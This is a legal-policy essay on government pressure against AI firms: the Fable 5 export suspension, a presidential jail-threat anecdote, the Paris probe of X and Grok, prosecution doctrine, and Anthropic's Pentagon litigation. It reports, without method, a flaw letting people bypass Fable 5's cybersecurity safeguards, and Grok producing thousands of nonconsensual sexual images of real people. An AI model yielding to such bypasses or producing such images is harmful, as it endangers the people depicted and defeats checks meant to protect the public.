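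Rozenshtein has suggested that the government could instead treat individual answers as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop a controlled item. That would avoid the argument about release, since the customer plainly receives the answer. But the department restricted the two models as a whole, and did not identify the dangerous answers or the controlled items they would help someone build.

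The department's choice of regulation was also odd. It cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by people from a short list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to all foreign nationals, so even a Canadian nurse lost access. The department also cited a section of the statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which suits a frontier model much better.

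Lawyers who specialise in the subject disagree about whether the government was wrong. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, points out that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and sees a frontier model, which has both civilian and military uses, as exactly the kind of capability they exist to govern. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was plausible and the facts were unclear. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June, but the case became much less urgent when the government lifted the order a week later. Nobody knows how the courts would have ruled, and Anthropic had to decide within hours.

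### Why the government acted, and how the order ended

The government worried that someone could bypass the safeguards that kept Fable 5 from helping with certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past*, written for defence contractors, gathers the newspaper reports on how officials came to that view. A researcher at Amazon found the flaw, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reported it to the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House cyber director then told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the National Security Agency had verified it. One outlet also reported suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to the model.

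If all of that is accurate, officials had a serious reason to act the same day. A hostile group with a first-rate tool for breaking into computers could do a lot of damage in the months it takes to write a regulation. But Forecast International finds the report about China curious, because officials would presumably have told Anthropic about such a group, and the company's statement didn't mention one. Anthropic described the flaw as narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

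Critics suspect, for two main reasons, that the flaw wasn't the only reason officials pulled Fable 5. Ten days earlier, the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release and said it was not creating compulsory licensing. The executive order gave officials 60 days to develop a secret test for deciding which models were powerful enough to worry about, so they almost certainly pulled Fable 5 before they had one. CEPA, a Washington think tank, adds that both the American and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, and that the administration disabled it within 24 hours of a complaint from another company.

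The other reason is that Anthropic and the administration were already fighting in court over the Pentagon's decision earlier in the year to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Keeping Pace News' *Lessons Being Learned with Fable* summarises an open letter whose signatories argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi 2.7, had similar capabilities to Fable 5, so withdrawing it hurt American defenders without doing much to hinder attackers. If they were right about the other models, it is fair to ask why the administration sent a letter only to Anthropic. The administration could answer that nobody had brought it a verified flaw in the others.

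Some of the evidence suggests that revenge was not the main motive. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and resells its models, so it had money to lose from the order and no obvious wish to see Anthropic punished. The administration also dropped the restriction in less than three weeks. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, officials withdrew their demand for a licence on 30 June, after Anthropic had promised to tighten security. Anthropic added safeguards that block some cybersecurity requests and pass them to a weaker model. Those terms match the government's stated concern, and an official who mainly wanted revenge would have had little reason to settle for them.

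Anthropic's two-week standoff with the government also shows that a government can have leverage over a company without charging it. Anthropic negotiated while its best product was off the market, and there was no published standard for how much security would be enough. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce". A company in that position might agree to measures that were unnecessary or overdue, and outsiders could not tell which.

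Amodei had argued that month that the government should be able to block a model if an independent assessment finds unacceptable risks in cybersecurity or three other areas. Forecast International thinks this would have weakened a lawsuit. But Amodei had also asked for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and the letter came with none. Bullock argues that even if the order was justified, the government was unprepared and had to improvise with legally doubtful powers not designed for frontier AI. Bullock thinks Congress should fix this with legislation.

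### A threat of jail on *60 Minutes*

In a *60 Minutes* interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, broadcast by CBS on 8 November 2026, President Trump recalled that an executive had been reported to the government for "doing something bad with AI" (CBS News, *Read the full transcript of Ross Douthat's interview with President Trump*, 2026). According to Trump, officials asked the executive, "Do you like the color orange?", and advised spending a last evening at home with the family before going to jail in the morning. Trump said the executive then "totally changed everything".

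Trump said in an interview that a jail warning had changed the behavior of an AI company's leader. Asked whether this was the leader of a major AI company, he answered that it was one of the big ones. EconoTimes' *Trump Says Jail Warning Changed Unnamed AI Company Leader's Behavior* (2026) notes that Trump didn't name the person or company, describe the conduct, cite a law, or say who had called or when, and that the interview identified no investigation. Because the company has not been identified, there is no response from it to report.

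Trump had already made a similar claim in a social-media post on 14 September, saying he had stopped "AI people", Amodei among them, from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things (Yildirim, 2026, *Trump Says He Told an AI Executive to Kiss His Family Goodbye*). It is unclear whether both accounts refer to the same incident. Yildirim reasons that the wife and children in the November version do not fit either Amodei or OpenAI's Sam Altman, though they may be an embellishment. Trump may also have exaggerated the call or combined several conversations into one.

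Even if the call took place much as he described, a president can't lawfully jail anyone overnight. Before making an arrest, police need probable cause to believe that the person has committed a crime, and if they have no warrant, a judge normally has to review the arrest within 48 hours. An innocent executive with a calm lawyer could have refused and expected, if arrested, to be released within a week.

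The threat can work anyway, because it asks the executive to compare two costs that have little to do with guilt. Say that the disputed conduct is a new feature worth $50 million to the company, and that the arrest of its chief executive would cost it $1 billion in lost business, even if prosecutors dropped the case a month later. Removing the feature is the cheaper choice whenever

probability that the officials mean it × $1 billion > $50 million,

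or whenever that probability is above 5 per cent. Whether the feature is legal matters only so far as it affects what the officials will do. And the calculation leaves out the executive's own fear of a cell.

Once the executive gives in, courts have no indictment to dismiss and may have no subpoena or search warrant to review. The executive could in theory sue over the threat, but that would reveal it to investors and customers and provoke the people who made it. An executive who has already complied therefore has good reason to stay quiet. The public would probably never have heard of this case if the president hadn't talked about it.

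None of this proves abuse, because prosecutors and regulators often warn people before charging them, and a warning is lenient if a crime was under way. If the executive was about to release something that would have helped terrorists, the phone call may have prevented a disaster. If the conduct was legal, however, the government used the threat of prison to give an order it had no authority to give. Trump said he doubted the executive had acted maliciously. That makes a jail threat look harsher, but it doesn't settle whether the conduct was criminal, because people can commit crimes knowingly or recklessly without malice.

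Trump offered the story as reassurance that AI risks are manageable and that the Justice Department can deal with them as they come up. Three days earlier, the department had announced a task force on unlawful uses of what the administration calls super intelligence, but it did not connect the task force to the story. The September post had said more bluntly that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

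This approach can be faster than legislation. By Trump's account the executive changed course at once, while California's civil disclosure law came more than a year after the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. But a private warning corrects only the person who receives it, because other developers aren't told what the mistake was and so can't avoid it. The method also depends entirely on the judgment of the official who gives the warning. A president who thought the dangers of AI were a hoax would give different warnings from one who thought AI might kill everybody, even if the law stayed the same.

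### The Paris investigation of X and Grok

The Paris case, unlike the two American episodes, is an ordinary criminal investigation with named suspects. Prosecutors opened it in January 2025 after Éric Bothorel, a legislator from President Macron's party, complained that X, Elon Musk's social network, had skewed the algorithm that decides what its users see. X denied this and called the investigation politically motivated.

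The case grew a year later, when users of X got its chatbot, Grok, to produce thousands of sexual images of real people without their consent. According to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*, Bothorel and a Socialist legislator, Arthur Delaporte, reported the matter to the prosecutors, who added it to their investigation. On 3 February 2026, French police and Europol, the European Union's police agency, searched X's Paris office. By then, the suspected offences included sexualised deepfakes of women and children, Holocaust denial by the chatbot, and the promotion of far-right extremist content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026).

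Musk did not attend an interview on 20 April. On 7 May prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which puts independent investigating judges in charge. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three of the companies under formal investigation. In France, formal investigation requires serious or consistent evidence and gives the suspect access to the case file. It is not a finding of guilt, and many such cases end without a trial. If a suspect does not appear, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation.

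At the end of August, the prosecutors were still asking for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. Johanna Brousse, the head of their cybercrime section, had called for this in a book about her struggle with him, according to *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026). The decision belongs to the judges, but publishing the book was unhelpful because it gives Musk a much better argument that the case is personal.

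X's complaint is weakest for the sexual images. The images existed, legislators from rival parties reported them, and British, European Union and Californian authorities opened investigations in the same month. Making or distributing sexual images of children is a crime in nearly every country, and France has a specific offence for sexual deepfakes, with up to two years in prison and a fine of €60,000. Prosecutors still have to show that X or its managers are responsible for what users asked Grok to do. This is a hard question of intent, similar to the one facing Florida's investigators, but a French prosecutor with no opinion about Musk would have raised it too.

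The allegation about the algorithm relies on a French law that punishes anyone who hinders or distorts the working of a data-processing system with up to five years in prison. Legislators wrote this offence with hackers in mind, but prosecutors are applying it to a company's choices about its own product. Every social network constantly adjusts how it ranks posts, and some users will always think the result is distorted. If a court accepts the theory without limiting it, prosecutors could use it against almost any platform, much as American prosecutors once used a ban on exceeding "authorized access" to a computer against employees who broke office rules. Because the case involves a politician's complaint, a vague offence and a famous opponent of the government, it would be reasonable to want unusually good evidence.

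The size of the fines also suggests that a warrant that makes it awkward for Musk to travel in Europe would put more pressure on him than a fine would. French law multiplies the maximum fine by five for companies, but a single deepfake offence could still cost X only €300,000, which Musk would hardly notice.

### Complaints about the Biden administration

Musk also accused American prosecutors of political motives before he was close to any administration. In August 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, his rocket company, for refusing to hire refugees and people with asylum. The department said that only one of the more than 10,000 people hired over almost four years had applied as somebody with asylum. It sued under a civil law against discrimination by citizenship status, and sought back pay and fines. Musk called the suit a weaponisation of the department.

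Musk's defence was based on export controls. SpaceX builds rockets, and releasing rocket technology to a foreign national can be a crime, for the same reason that Fable 5 might have been off limits to Anthropic's foreign staff. Musk said officials had repeatedly told the company that hiring anyone who was not a permanent resident would be a crime. The department replied that the export rules treat refugees and people with asylum like citizens, and the text of the rules supports this. The company's caution is still understandable, because breaking the export rules risked prison, while unlawfully refusing to hire someone risked a civil suit.

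The department opened its investigation in 2020, under President Trump, so the case is hard to explain simply as Democrats pursuing an enemy. It dropped the case in February 2025, a month after Trump returned to office, when Musk was one of his closest advisers and had spent more than $250 million helping to elect him. The timing of the dismissal gives at least as much reason for suspicion as the filing does. But the department also had an ordinary reason to give up, because a federal judge in Texas had already halted the proceedings over how it appointed its in-house judges.

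Cryptocurrency companies made a less partisan complaint, that the government had refused to write clear rules and then punished them for breaking unclear ones. Whether a digital token counts as a security depends largely on a test that the Supreme Court devised in a 1946 case about Florida orange groves. In 2022 Coinbase, the largest American exchange, asked the SEC for rules on the question. The SEC had not yet answered when it sued Coinbase in June 2023 for running an unregistered exchange.

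The SEC argued that the law was clear enough and that Coinbase just didn't like it. In March 2024 a federal judge let most of the agency's suit go ahead, but in January 2025 an appeals court held that the agency had not properly explained its refusal to write rules. The SEC dropped the case the following month, before the courts had settled whether the law was clear enough.

The phrase "regulation by prosecution" fits the criminal case of Roman Storm better than the Coinbase case, which was civil. Storm helped create Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' digital coins so that outsiders can't trace them. North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money. In August 2023 prosecutors charged Storm with conspiring to launder money, evade sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Storm argued that he had only written software, and that nobody controlled the coins passing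 through it. Treasury guidance from 2019 had suggested that people who only supply such software don't need a licence.

In April 2025, Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors not to pursue crypto mixing services such as Tornado Cash for what their users do. The Justice Department still tried Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers, that July. The jury convicted him on the licensing charge but couldn't agree on the other two. The prosecution began under one administration, and the next continued it after announcing that it disapproved of such cases. That looks more like institutional momentum than persecution. The case should still interest AI developers, because Storm faced prison under a rule whose application to his software the government itself had left in doubt, and over harm that other people did with it.

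### Vague law, criminal law, or neither

The episodes differ in what officials needed in order to apply pressure.

| Episode | Did officials need unclear law? | Did they need criminal law? | What is unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 letter | Yes, on what counts as an export | Probably not, given the civil penalties | How dangerous the flaw was, and whether hostility to Anthropic played a part |
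| *60 Minutes* threat | Unknown, since Trump named no law | Yes | Whether the call happened as described, and whether anyone had broken a law |
| Paris, sexual images | Mostly not | Yes | What X's managers knew and intended |
| Paris, algorithm | Yes | Yes | Whether X skewed it, and whether the offence covers that |
| SpaceX | No | No | Whether politics influenced the filing or the dismissal |
| Coinbase | Yes | No | Whether the tokens were securities |
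| Tornado Cash | Yes | Yes | Whether Storm agreed to help launderers |

The letter to Anthropic had the largest immediate effect of anything in the table, and it would probably have worked just as well if export violations had carried no prison term. If Congress had explicitly authorized the Commerce Department to suspend dangerous models, there would be no argument over the word "release", but officials could still have sent the same letter. A clear law would have helped Anthropic only if it had also specified what officials must show before they act.

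Criminal law seems to matter most when the target is a person. Companies fear losing customers and revenue, and a civil order can threaten both. The *60 Minutes* story would make no sense if the threat had been a fine instead of jail, because shareholders would have paid the fine and the executive could have consulted the board and the lawyers before acting. The summons to Musk also targeted him personally, though he ignored it.

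No crime had been written for frontier AI, so these officials used export rules, hacking laws and a licensing statute for money transmitters. The absence of AI offences therefore protects developers less than critics of such offences sometimes suggest. Adding one could still do harm. Whoever made the call that Trump described apparently had to threaten jail without naming a crime, and a good lawyer could have asked which one applied. A law against "operating AI irresponsibly" would have given the caller a crime to name.

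## What courts can do about politically motivated prosecution

A company executive who thinks a charge is political can ask a judge to dismiss it without arguing about guilt. These requests rarely succeed because judges presume that prosecutors have acted properly unless the defendant produces clear evidence otherwise. Judges do this partly because the Constitution assigns prosecution to the executive branch.

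### Selective prosecution

A defendant who claims selective prosecution may well be guilty, and objects only that prosecutors spared others for a forbidden reason. *Wayte v. United States* (1985) sets out what the defendant must prove. David Wayte refused to register for the military draft and wrote to officials to say so. Hundreds of thousands of other young men hadn't registered either, but the government charged only a handful, all of whom had reported themselves or been reported by others.

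The Supreme Court let Wayte's prosecution stand. A defendant who claims selective prosecution has to show both a discriminatory effect, meaning that the government didn't prosecute similar people, and a discriminatory purpose, meaning that it chose the defendant because of a protected trait or opinion. Officials knew that their policy would mostly lead to the prosecution of outspoken protesters, but Wayte hadn't shown that they adopted it in order to prosecute them.

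Proof of a prosecutor's purpose is usually in the prosecution's own files, but under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), defendants need some of that proof before they can see the files. In that case, Black defendants accused of dealing crack cocaine in Los Angeles showed that all 24 such cases the local federal defender's office closed in 1991 had Black defendants. The Supreme Court held that they couldn't see the files without credible evidence that prosecutors had spared similar suspects of other races.

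The standard example of sufficient proof of discriminatory enforcement is *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886). San Francisco required permission to run a laundry in a wooden building. Officials refused about 200 Chinese applicants and approved nearly all of the 80 or so others. The Supreme Court ordered the release of the Chinese owners jailed for operating without permission.

A frontier developer could never assemble figures like those, because it has only a few rivals. One federal appeals court treats two suspects as similar only if no legitimate factor could justify charging one and sparing the other. Suppose there are four such factors: whether anyone was hurt, whether the developer reported the incident itself, whether it had ignored a warning, and whether it cooperated. If each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, the chance that a particular rival matches the defendant on all four is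 1/16. With five rivals, all of which have broken the same law, the chance that at least one matches is

1 − (15/16)^5 = 28 per cent.

If prosecutors can point to a fifth factor, the chance of finding a match falls to about 15 per cent. In an industry with 400 lawbreaking companies, about 25 of the other 399 would match on the original four factors. The defence was designed for crimes that many people commit, so a developer may fail to find a match even when the prosecutor is openly biased.

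The developer would also need to know what its rivals had done. California exempts the incident reports it receives from developers from public-records requests, so the best evidence that the state had spared a competitor might be in government files closed to the public.

### Vindictive prosecution

A defendant can prove vindictive prosecution by showing that prosecutors brought or increased a charge to punish the use of a legal right, without having to compare the case with anyone else's.

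Courts can most easily address improper motives for prosecution after a conviction. In *Blackledge v. Perry* (1974), Perry, a North Carolina prisoner convicted of a minor assault, used his right to a new trial in a higher court, and the prosecutor responded by charging him with a felony for the same fight. The Supreme Court found the risk of retaliation realistic enough to presume it, so Perry didn't have to prove that the prosecutor meant to retaliate.

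Courts seldom presume vindictiveness when a prosecutor increases the charges before trial. In *United States v. Goodwin* (1982), the defendant asked for a jury trial on misdemeanour charges, and a new prosecutor then obtained a felony indictment. The Supreme Court declined to presume vindictiveness because prosecutors are still deciding what charges a case warrants at that stage, so a heavier charge may have an innocent explanation. Goodwin could still have won with direct proof of a vindictive motive, but prosecutors rarely put such a motive in writing.

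*Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978) matters more for prosecutorial leverage. Paul Hayes was charged with forging a cheque for $88.30. The prosecutor offered to recommend five years in prison if Hayes pleaded guilty, and threatened to charge him as a habitual criminal, which meant a life sentence, if he didn't. Hayes refused, was convicted and received a life sentence. The prosecutor admitted that he had added the charge because Hayes wouldn't plead guilty. The Court upheld the sentence by 5 votes to 4, holding that this was ordinary bargaining as long as the evidence supported the charge and the defendant was free to refuse the offer.

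An AI company would have little basis to object if prosecutors threatened a second, well-supported charge unless it settled the first. It would have a stronger claim if they charged it for criticising the government, since such criticism isn't part of any plea negotiation, but it would have to prove that this was why they charged it.

### Suing over retaliation

A company can also sue officials who retaliate against its speech, but *Hartman v. Moore* (2006) shows how difficult this is when the retaliation is a criminal charge.

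William Moore ran a company that made machines for reading addresses on envelopes, and he had lobbied against the Postal Service's plans for sorting mail. Postal inspectors investigated him and pressed for charges. A judge acquitted him and his company partway through the trial because the evidence was too weak. Moore couldn't sue the prosecutor, who had absolute immunity for the decision to charge, so he sued the inspectors. Eighteen years after the indictment, the Supreme Court ruled that he had to prove the inspectors lacked probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis for believing he had committed a crime.

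*Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019) applied much the same rule to arrests, with an exception for offences such as jaywalking, for which officers rarely make arrests. *Gonzalez v. Trevino* (2024) made the exception easier to use. A Texas councilwoman arrested for removing a government document could rely on a survey of past cases that found nobody else charged for similar conduct. She didn't need to identify someone who had done almost the same thing without being arrested. A developer charged under a new AI offence would have no past cases to survey.

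Under these rulings, a broadly worded offence weakens one of the remedies for abusive prosecution. If it is a crime to release a model that poses "an unreasonable risk", prosecutors could probably show probable cause against any leading developer, which would usually defeat the developer's suit over the prosecution even if they had acted out of spite. If the crime is failing to file a test report, a developer that filed one can show that the charge had no basis.

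Officials sometimes pressure a company's business partners instead. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, a New York insurance regulator, told the insurer Lloyd's she would be less interested in its unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment, because officials may criticise a speaker but may not threaten third parties in order to suppress the speech. The NRA still didn't get damages, because in 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages when the law wasn't clear at the time.

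*Vullo* would help a developer whose cloud provider dropped it after the government threatened the provider over the developer's public statements. It applies less well to the jail threat President Trump described on *60 Minutes*, because officials apparently wanted the executive to change the company's conduct rather than its speech.

### The Comey and James indictments

On 20 September 2025, President Trump posted a message to his attorney general complaining that nobody had charged James Comey, the FBI director he had fired, or Letitia James, the New York attorney general who had won a civil fraud case against him. The federal prosecutor for eastern Virginia had just left under pressure after doubting the evidence. The job went to Lindsey Halligan, a White House aide who had been one of Trump's personal lawyers and had never prosecuted a case.

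Five days after the post, a grand jury indicted Comey for lying to Congress and obstructing its work, but rejected a third charge. In October another grand jury indicted James for bank fraud over a mortgage. Both pleaded not guilty and asked the court to dismiss the charges as vindictive. The president had publicly demanded their prosecution by name, and defendants rarely have such good evidence of motive. The government replied that Halligan had made her own decision to prosecute.

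On 24 November, Judge Cameron Currie dismissed both cases because Halligan's appointment was unlawful, so the judges never had to decide who was right. The attorney general can fill such a vacancy for 120 days, after which the district's judges may choose a temporary replacement. Halligan's predecessor had already used up the 120 days. The dismissals left prosecutors free to try again, and the Justice Department appealed. In December, two grand juries refused to re-indict James. In April 2026, prosecutors in North Carolina charged Comey with a different crime, threatening the president, over a photograph of seashells arranged to read "86 47".

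The flaw in Halligan's appointment won't protect a future defendant whose prosecutor was lawfully appointed. If such a prosecutor had signed the same indictments, Comey and James would have had to get them dismissed as vindictive or go to trial.

Judges have taken claims of bad motive seriously in other recent cases. After Kilmar Abrego Garcia successfully challenged his wrongful deportation to El Salvador, the government charged him with smuggling migrants, based on a 2022 traffic stop. In October 2025 a federal judge in Tennessee found a realistic likelihood of vindictiveness and ordered prosecutors to hand over evidence. In March 2026 Judge James Boasberg in Washington blocked subpoenas to the Federal Reserve, finding that their main purpose was to put pressure on its chair, Jerome Powell. That ruling may be more useful to a company because it came before any charge. In both cases, though,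 senior officials had talked about the target in public, and the judges would have had much less evidence of motive if those officials had been more discreet.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The best-documented retaliation case involving an AI company is civil, although it included a threat of prosecution. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of how it began. The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.

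The Pentagon had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law didn't anticipate what AI can do. It also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

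On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Amodei did not, Hegseth threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

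Amodei refused in a public statement on the 26th. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He called it a "radical left, woke company" and warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help with the transition. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including non-military work. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. A day later, the official who had written the Pentagon's risk assessment emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

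The government relied on two similar statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It sued before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco over the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the government's use of the first statute. Challenges under the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

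On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which temporarily blocked the measures before her but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the parallel designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference with how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

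### Judge Lin's August ruling

On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. To decide the free speech question, Lin asked whether Anthropic had engaged in protected speech, whether the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and whether the speech was a substantial reason for that response. Once Anthropic had shown all three, the government had to prove that it would have responded the same way even without the speech.

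Lin found that it hadn't. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the Pentagon's four-page risk assessment listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a high security clearance and a contract worth up to $200 million. The government also kept seeking Anthropic's help, later including work with its Mythos model, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

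The assessment also got the technology wrong. It mainly warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change its behaviour during an operation. But Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government eventually stopped claiming otherwise. It argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws, which is true of any supplier's model. Lin held that the Constitution required the government to give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting, partly because the company could easily have corrected the mistake.

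The designation also failed under the statute, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as aimed at hidden tampering, not at a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms. Officials had also skipped required steps. They never explained why milder measures wouldn't work, and the risk assessment came from the Pentagon's negotiator instead of its intelligence under secretary. The government didn't defend Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic.

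The America First Policy Institute, the only outside group to file a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, agreed that invoking national security can't end judicial review. But it argued that a company embedded in military systems can't expect to keep a private veto over lawful operations.

### The D.C. Circuit's contrary ruling

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the parallel designation by 2 votes to 1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It found ample support for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a risk. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over its use in an overseas operation had also left officials unsure whether it would work when they needed it.

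The wording of the second statute made this easier. It refers to "any person" instead of an "adversary", and includes the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product to "deny" its use. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority gave these verbs neutral dictionary meanings, so it judged Anthropic's conduct regardless of motive. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read the same list as covering "nefarious actors" who use deception. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic, warns that the majority's reading treats open licensing terms like sabotage. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) similarly criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

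The majority thought the Pentagon satisfied due process by notifying Anthropic promptly and letting it contest the decision afterwards. The second statute allows officials to delay notice when there is an urgent national security need.

The free-speech claim failed for lack of causation. The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion harmed the company. But it noted, in a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January, and acted only when the company finally refused the contract term. Henderson didn't reach this question because she thought the statute didn't authorise the exclusion.

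Both courts asked what had changed in February. Lin pointed to the public quarrel, because the Pentagon had tolerated the restrictions for two years. The majority noted that the Pentagon had tolerated the advocacy for just as long, and concluded that the change was the refusal. The timing can't show which view is right, because Amodei's statement of 26 February both refused the Pentagon and criticized it publicly.

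The majority seems right that Anthropic could probably have avoided the whole affair by signing, since Hegseth had offered that. Lin better explains the scale of the response. An unwanted contract term is a reason to stop buying Claude, but it doesn't explain why a company that sells boots to the army must stop using Claude for its accounts. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, so both courts could be partly right about motive.

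On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had still not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban.

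### Why Anthropic could sue

Anthropic got a court order 27 days after Trump's post. It might have waited far longer if the government had charged it with a crime instead, and might never have reached a judge if an official had made the threat privately.

| | Supply-chain designation | Criminal charge | Private threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a judge can review | A formal order | The indictment, normally only within the criminal case | Possibly nothing but a disputed conversation |
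| How the company learns officials' reasons | The government must file its record | It must first produce credible evidence of a bad motive | It must sue and survive an early motion to dismiss |
| What happens if the company did break a law | It can still win | It can still get the charge dismissed, but usually can't win damages for retaliation | It can still win if the threat was meant to suppress speech |

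The agency's record made the biggest difference. Federal law lets companies challenge an agency's final decisions, and the agency then has to show the court what it relied on. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation, set out in a four-page memo, only through the lawsuit, and the memo's weakness became central to Lin's ruling. Under *Armstrong*, a criminal defendant would have needed evidence of bias before seeing anything similar.

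A decision to investigate or prosecute usually isn't open to this kind of challenge. Judges expect defendants to raise their objections in the criminal case, and federal judges are especially reluctant to interrupt a state prosecution. Most export-control decisions, such as the letter that took Fable 5 offline, can't be challenged this way either.

If prosecutors had acted on Trump's warning and charged Anthropic under a broad AI offence, the company could have cited his post and Hegseth's as evidence of vindictiveness, as Comey did with Trump's message to the attorney general. But it would have been under indictment while it made that argument. Even without charges, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation.

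### Grand juries, trial juries and proof

Defenders of criminal enforcement can reply that motive matters less than these doctrines suggest, because a prosecutor still has to persuade a grand jury to approve the charge and a trial jury to convict. Hegseth did not need a jury's approval to designate Anthropic, so in that respect a criminal charge is harder to abuse than a civil designation.

Recent events support this. Besides the two grand juries that refused to indict James again, one in Washington refused in February 2026 to indict six Democratic members of Congress who had reminded soldiers in a video that they could disobey illegal orders. Such refusals used to be extremely rare. In fiscal year 2010, grand juries refused in only 11 of about 162,000 federal cases. That could mean prosecutors brought only strong cases or grand juries approved nearly anything. The recent refusals suggest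 that jurors can recognise a political case when it involves famous people and a simple story. They may find it harder to judge whether a developer ran enough tests on a model, especially since prosecutors don't have to show them evidence that favours the suspect. If jurors do refuse, prosecutors can ask another grand jury, as they did with James.

The standard of proof protects the innocent, but it doesn't help a guilty company that prosecutors singled out. The judge would probably exclude evidence that the company's rivals had done the same, because it has no bearing on guilt.

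Most cases never reach a trial jury. Of the 71,954 defendants in federal criminal cases that ended in the 2022 fiscal year, about 90 per cent pleaded guilty and only 290 were acquitted at trial. Companies often settle before or just after a charge, since an acquittal may not bring back customers lost because of an indictment.

Judges have little power over deferred prosecution agreements. In *United States v. Fokker Services* (2016), a trial judge rejected one with an aerospace company as too lenient, and the D.C. Circuit overruled him because charging decisions belong to prosecutors. A judge who thought an agreement too harsh would face the same obstacle, and the company would already have told the court it agreed. A court can do even less for the rivals of a favoured company, because private parties generally can't sue to make the government prosecute someone else.

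Judges have some say when prosecutors want to drop a charge. In February 2025 the Justice Department asked to dismiss its corruption case against New York's mayor, Eric Adams, while keeping the right to bring it back. Judge Dale Ho thought this would leave the impression that the mayor's freedom depended on helping with the administration's immigration policy, so in April he dismissed the case permanently. Ho could remove the threat of renewed charges because prosecutors had already filed an indictment. When prosecutors only warn someone privately, there is no case for a judge to dismiss.

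## How to design enforcement that is harder to misuse

Judges can do little about a threat of prosecution that never becomes a case, so most of the protection against misuse has to come from how legislators write the law and whom they let enforce it. The simplest option is to leave criminal penalties out of AI safety laws. Whether that would help depends on how much pressure officials can apply without them.

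### Civil pressure on OpenAI

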